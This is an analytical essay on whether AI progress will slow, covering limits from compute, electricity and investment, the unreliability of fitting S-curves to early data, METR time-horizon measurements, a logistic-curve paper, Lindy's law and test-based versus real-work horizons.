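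Greenblatt's formula roughly estimates how much AI labour could make up for this. If experiment compute grew 1.5 times a year instead of 3.75 times, research labour would have to grow about 2.1 times as much each year as before to keep research output growing at the same rate. Quickly improving AI assistants could make that possible for a while, but hiring more human researchers never could.

Even if software research speeds up, chip supply can't grow quickly, because a new factory takes several years to build. AI may help engineers design better chips within months, but manufacturers still have to make them in existing factories with scarce machines.

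Electricity becomes a problem because compute grows faster than chip efficiency. Nvidia's chips have been getting 27 to 55% more efficient each year. If total compute grows 3.75 times a year, power demand grows 2.4 to 3 times a year. At that rate, a company that uses one gigawatt today would need 14 to 26 gigawatts in three years, while the whole United States uses just under 500 gigawatts on average.

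By comparison, the International Energy Agency expected in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres would increase their electricity use from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, or about 15% a year. AI's electricity use can grow faster than this total by displacing other computing, but only for a time. New power lines and power stations also take years to build.

Money is the limit that could change fastest. If hardware spending multiplies by 2.5 each year, a company that spends $50 billion this year would have to spend about $780 billion in three years. Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support large increases. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 8 times on an annual basis in 2026 up to the time of writing.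 Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the average growth rate rises with Anthropic's share even if neither company speeds up.

In autumn 2026 investors became less willing to invest in this growth. On 5 November, the day METR published its assessment, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, and that the Democrats' midterm victory might slow data centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip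 Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

A fall in share prices would have little immediate effect on compute, because data centres would keep their existing chips and companies have already ordered much of the equipment they will install next year. It could reduce spending later, if companies that rely on outside funding had to pay more for it or cancel projects. Companies with large profits from other products, such as Google, would have an advantage over those that need to raise money. A cut in spending would first slow the growth of compute, including compute for experiments, and might affect the models only a year or more later.

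## Whether a slowdown can be seen in advance

AI companies can't keep multiplying their spending every year, so progress will slow at some point unless better algorithms compensate. People have mostly tried to predict when the slowdown will come by fitting a curve to past results and looking for the bend. The logistic formula shows why this hardly works with early data.

### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

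Every logistic curve has a matching exponential, the path it would follow if it had no ceiling. Dividing one by the other gives a simple result:

logistic ÷ exponential = 1 − y/K

where y is the current level and K is the ceiling. A technique at 5% of its ceiling is therefore only 5% below the exponential. The gap reaches 20% at a fifth of the ceiling and 50% at the inflection point. If the technique doubles every four months at first, it goes from 5% of its ceiling to the inflection point in 17 months.

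Small errors in early data cause large errors in the estimated ceiling. Suppose the true ceiling is 100, and someone measures the technique at three evenly spaced dates, when its level is 1.30, 2.56 and 5.00. Three points determine a logistic curve exactly. The table shows the ceiling they would calculate if the first two measurements were right and the last was slightly off.

| Last measurement | Error | Calculated ceiling |
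|---|---|---|
| 4.85 | 3% too low | 29 |
| 4.95 | 1% too low | 56 |
| 5.00 | None | 100 |
| 5.05 | 1% too high | About 500 |
| 5.15 | 3% too high | None |

In the last row, the points rise faster than an exponential, so no logistic curve fits them. More measurements help, because their errors partly cancel, but real errors are much larger than 3%. According to METR (2026), the uncertainty in a model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) is often a factor of two in either direction, mainly because the estimate depends on only about 230 tasks. A logistic curve doesn't fall to half the value of its exponential until the inflection point.

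The choice of tasks and formula matters most for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours on all the tasks but only about 7 on those that METR had kept private. The model's few failures on easy tasks raised the estimate, because they made the fitted curve shallower and so extended it further into the long tasks. If the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to 9 hours.

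An error that affects all models equally does less harm, because it shifts the whole trend without changing its shape. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47% but hardly change the doubling time. A more worrying bias, which couldn't be tested with the available data, would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would seem to slow as models reached them.

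The scale used to measure progress can also change the shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared human completion times for 228 tasks with how hard the tasks were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would move quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down.

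A test scored as a percentage has a ceiling known in advance, 100%, but people still fit exponentials to such scores. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises one fitted to GDPval, a test of professional work. The essay notes that the curve stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% about seven weeks later. The essay also concludes that AI itself is slowing down, but this doesn't follow.

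### Forecasts that levelled off too soon

Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted a logistic curve to the spread of internet use and put the ceiling at about 72% of the population. Internet use has since passed 90% in the United States and much of Europe, and about three-quarters of people worldwide are now online. This ceiling should have been easy to estimate, since it couldn't be above 100%. Smartphones probably explain part of the error, because they brought in people who had never wanted a computer or could not afford one.

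Forecasts of solar power missed by much more. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed annual installations levelling off near their current rate, but they grew from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 400 in 2024. The agency based its main scenarios on policies that governments had already adopted or announced, so they weren't pure forecasts. But cheaper panels led governments to adopt new policies, and the scenarios left that feedback out.

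The United Nations made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. It kept projecting that the declines were about to slow or reverse, but South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. The rate then rose slightly, years later than the forecasters had expected.

The solar and birth-rate examples come from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He was collecting premature predictions of a levelling-off, so his examples can't show how often such predictions fail. The opposite mistake, expecting growth to continue when it is about to slow, is also easy to find. Anyone who extended the growth of processor clock speeds in 2004 would have expected about 1,300 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest Intel desktop chip that year reached 6.2 gigahertz.

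AI forecasters have also expected too much. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was just over two hours. Progress had sped up, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer term, but there had been no very large jump.

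### An S-curve for AI

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged METR's conclusion that time horizons grow exponentially. They used METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had dismissed a logistic curve because its own fit put the inflection point far in the future. When the three researchers fitted a logistic curve to the newer data, the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

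They then offered a reason why growth could look exponential and still be about to stop. In their second model, a time horizon h is a product:

h = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model gains from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and "reasoning" is what it gains from learning to reason in writing. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and reasoning counts as zero for models without that training. The researchers multiply the two because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. In their fit, the base curve has its inflection point at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning took over as gains from pretraining slowed, and the gains from reasoning were about to slow too.

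A theorem in the paper describes a simplified case, in which k logistic curves multiply together and their inflection points are evenly spaced, α units of time apart. It has three phases:

1. Before the first inflection point, the product grows in proportion to e^(kx), where x is time. This is steady exponential growth.
2. Between the first and last inflection points, it is roughly e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
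3. After the last one, it lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The middle phase is easier to follow through the growth rate, which roughly equals the number of curves that haven't yet reached their inflection points. With three curves spaced well apart, the rate starts at 3 and falls to 2, then 1, then close to zero. Percentage growth can only fall in the theorem's product of curves, but Greenblatt's doubling times show that growth in the time horizon was rising, so the product can't describe what happened. The formula the researchers fitted can speed up for a while because it has a "1 +" in front of the reasoning term, which the theorem leaves out.

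Both versions have to level off, whatever the data are, because a product of any fixed number of curves with ceilings has a ceiling too. Growth continues only if somebody adds another curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they built this assumption into the model, and they leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely. The dispute is about that question, so the model can't help settle it.

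### The fit errors

The researchers compared five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the fitted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
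| Base and reasoning as flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The errors in the table are in minutes, so the S-curves' apparent easy win depends mostly on the latest models. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the sum of squares, while overestimating a two-second horizon by a factor of 100 adds only 11. A curve can therefore fit the early models very badly and still score well if it passes close to the last few. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% miss counts equally at any length, so it wasn't designed to minimize squared errors in minutes.

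The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. If c₂ is close to zero, the reasoning term disappears and the formula becomes a plain exponential, like METR's. With the best settings, it should therefore do at least as well as METR's curve. But its error is more than eight times as large because the researchers fitted the base-and-reasoning models to successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

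### What the models did next

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, came out two months after the single S-curve's inflection point, so that curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

METR had already measured a longer horizon before the paper appeared. Cotra recalls that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours when she made her forecasts for 2026 in January. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with about 12 hours, and even the low end of its wide confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was above the S-curve's ceiling. Some of the increase could come from a change in the test, because in January METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

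The version with two curves did better for longer, staying close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 before flattening. In November, however, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons more than doubled between early July and late November, when the model's curve levels off.

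METR's original exponential was also too low. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, as that trend implied, they would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026. The measured figure was nearly three times that and at least six times the S-curve's ceiling.

Cotra's own forecasts show how hard it is to correct for such misses. In January her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure is far closer to her first forecast, although the tasks have changed and METR might have measured a longer horizon on the old ones.

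Ge and colleagues were right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled while reasoning kept its products advancing. Their mistake was to treat the stall as the approach to a ceiling, because pretraining began to improve quickly again the same month the paper appeared. But they had presented their curve only as a plausible alternative, and had asked for later data to decide between the two.

### Alexander's rule of thumb

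In May 2026, Alexander gave the paper first place in a mock hall of fame for trends that people had wrongly expected to level off. He accepts that every exponential must end, but objects to assuming that it will end just when somebody analyses it. He thinks the best way to predict the end is to understand the process behind the trend. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast when the spread will slow. For anyone who doesn't understand the process, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend should continue for about as long as it already has.

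The rule follows from one assumption, that today is equally likely to be any moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted T years and will last L years in total. The fraction already over, T/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which means that T/L is at most T/(T + t). So

chance of lasting t more years = T / (T + t)

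Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes T seven years. The chance of lasting two more years is 7/9, or 78%, leaving a 22% chance that the trend ends sooner. The chance that it ends within five years is 42%, and within seven years 50%. (Seven more years is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula gives very long lives too much weight.)

The answer depends heavily on the starting date, which Alexander admits people choose somewhat arbitrarily. The table applies his formula to four possible dates.

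| Start of the trend | Years by May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% |
| Faster pretraining at OpenAI, February 2026 | 0.25 | 89% |

Alexander says time should be counted from when the trend last changed shape. Most measures of AI progress sped up in 2024, so by his rule the third row is a better choice than the second. The formula doesn't distinguish a slowdown from another acceleration, so 54% is the chance of either one, not of a slowdown alone.

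The assumption of ignorance is just as doubtful. The formula gives a healthy seven-year-old a 22% chance of dying within two years, which is absurd because we know how long people live. We know less about AI, but we know roughly how fast companies are adding chips, how much they spend and how long a power station takes to build. Today is also not a random moment in the trend, because few people asked how long AI progress would last until the progress was impressive.

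Alexander mainly uses the rule to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a levelling-off without explaining what will cause it, which is fair. But a 42% chance of the trend ending within five years is also a reason not to simply assume it will continue.

### Horizons on real work

Ramez Naam thinks both sides have been looking at the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares test-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. He uses an 80% success rate, which is closer to what an employer would need than 50%. To get the test-based horizon, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon that METR would be expected to find. He then divides that by the horizon on the company's real work.

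For the same models, the test-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam calculated a test-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

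In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong starting point, and METR's later measurements partly support this. Naam's 26.7 hours is for an 80% success rate, while Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours is for 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but only about one hour at 80%. If the newest models have a similar ratio, 27 hours at 50% means a little over two hours at 80%, and the gap to OpenAI's real work shrinks from 133 times to about 11. This supports Naam's complaint about extrapolations but suggests that the tests are less misleading than his headline figures imply.

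Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible, for example because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's fitted curve for a model like Opus 4.6, that would cut the 80% horizon from about an hour to about five minutes, with no change in the model's ability.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, an omission Naam criticises. But such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves.

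Other evidence also suggests that tests overstate the models' abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

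This kind of gap would not surprise METR. It compares its horizons to what a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

Shorter horizons on real work don't by themselves show a slowdown. If they are 33 times shorter but double just as fast, they are five doublings behind, or about 18 months at the current pace. Naam's claim about slow growth at OpenAI matters more than his ratios, because it would mean that real work is on a different curve. But the claim covers only four months, and people tend to give better models harder work, which could hide an improvement.

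### Fitting curves or modelling causes

People who fit an S-curve estimate its ceiling from the data, but with a model of the causes they can calculate the ceiling from other facts, without waiting for progress to slow. Engineers could work out the turbojet's limit from the temperature of the air entering the compressor, and Murphy worked out the lamp's from the sensitivity of the eye. Dennard and colleagues pointed out the leakage problem in 1974, about 30 years before it held up the industry.

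By this standard, Ge and colleagues' second model is still mostly curve fitting. They attribute progress to two causes, pretraining and reasoning, but estimate both ceilings from the same 15 time horizons. The model omits the supply of text, the cost of training and the number of problems a computer can grade, any of which could have given an independent estimate.

In September 2025, a curve fitted to OpenAI's losses would have shown a plateau, but Epoch AI predicted from the costs of training that the plateau wouldn't last. The losses started to fall quickly about five months later.

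If a company that spends $50 billion on AI hardware this year kept increasing its spending 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate, it would be spending more than the output of the whole world economy in less than nine years. Growth in investment must therefore slow well before then, whatever happens to the technology. Even if investment stopped growing, chips and algorithms would still provide growth of about 4.5-fold a year by Genewein and colleagues' estimates, so this model predicts slower growth rather than the plateau of an S-curve.

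Causal models include only the causes somebody has thought of. A careful model of pretraining written in 2023 could have been right about the cost of chips and the supply of text and still left out reasoning models. Overlooked causes can also make forecasters too confident in a successor, as when Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon.

The cause of a slowdown also determines how much warning there will be. A shortage of money would show up in cancelled orders a year or more before it affected the models. If a technique were running out of improvements, the first sign would be the slowdown itself, with results improving more slowly even as compute and research effort kept growing. Outsiders could see this only if companies published their spending on compute and research as well as their results.
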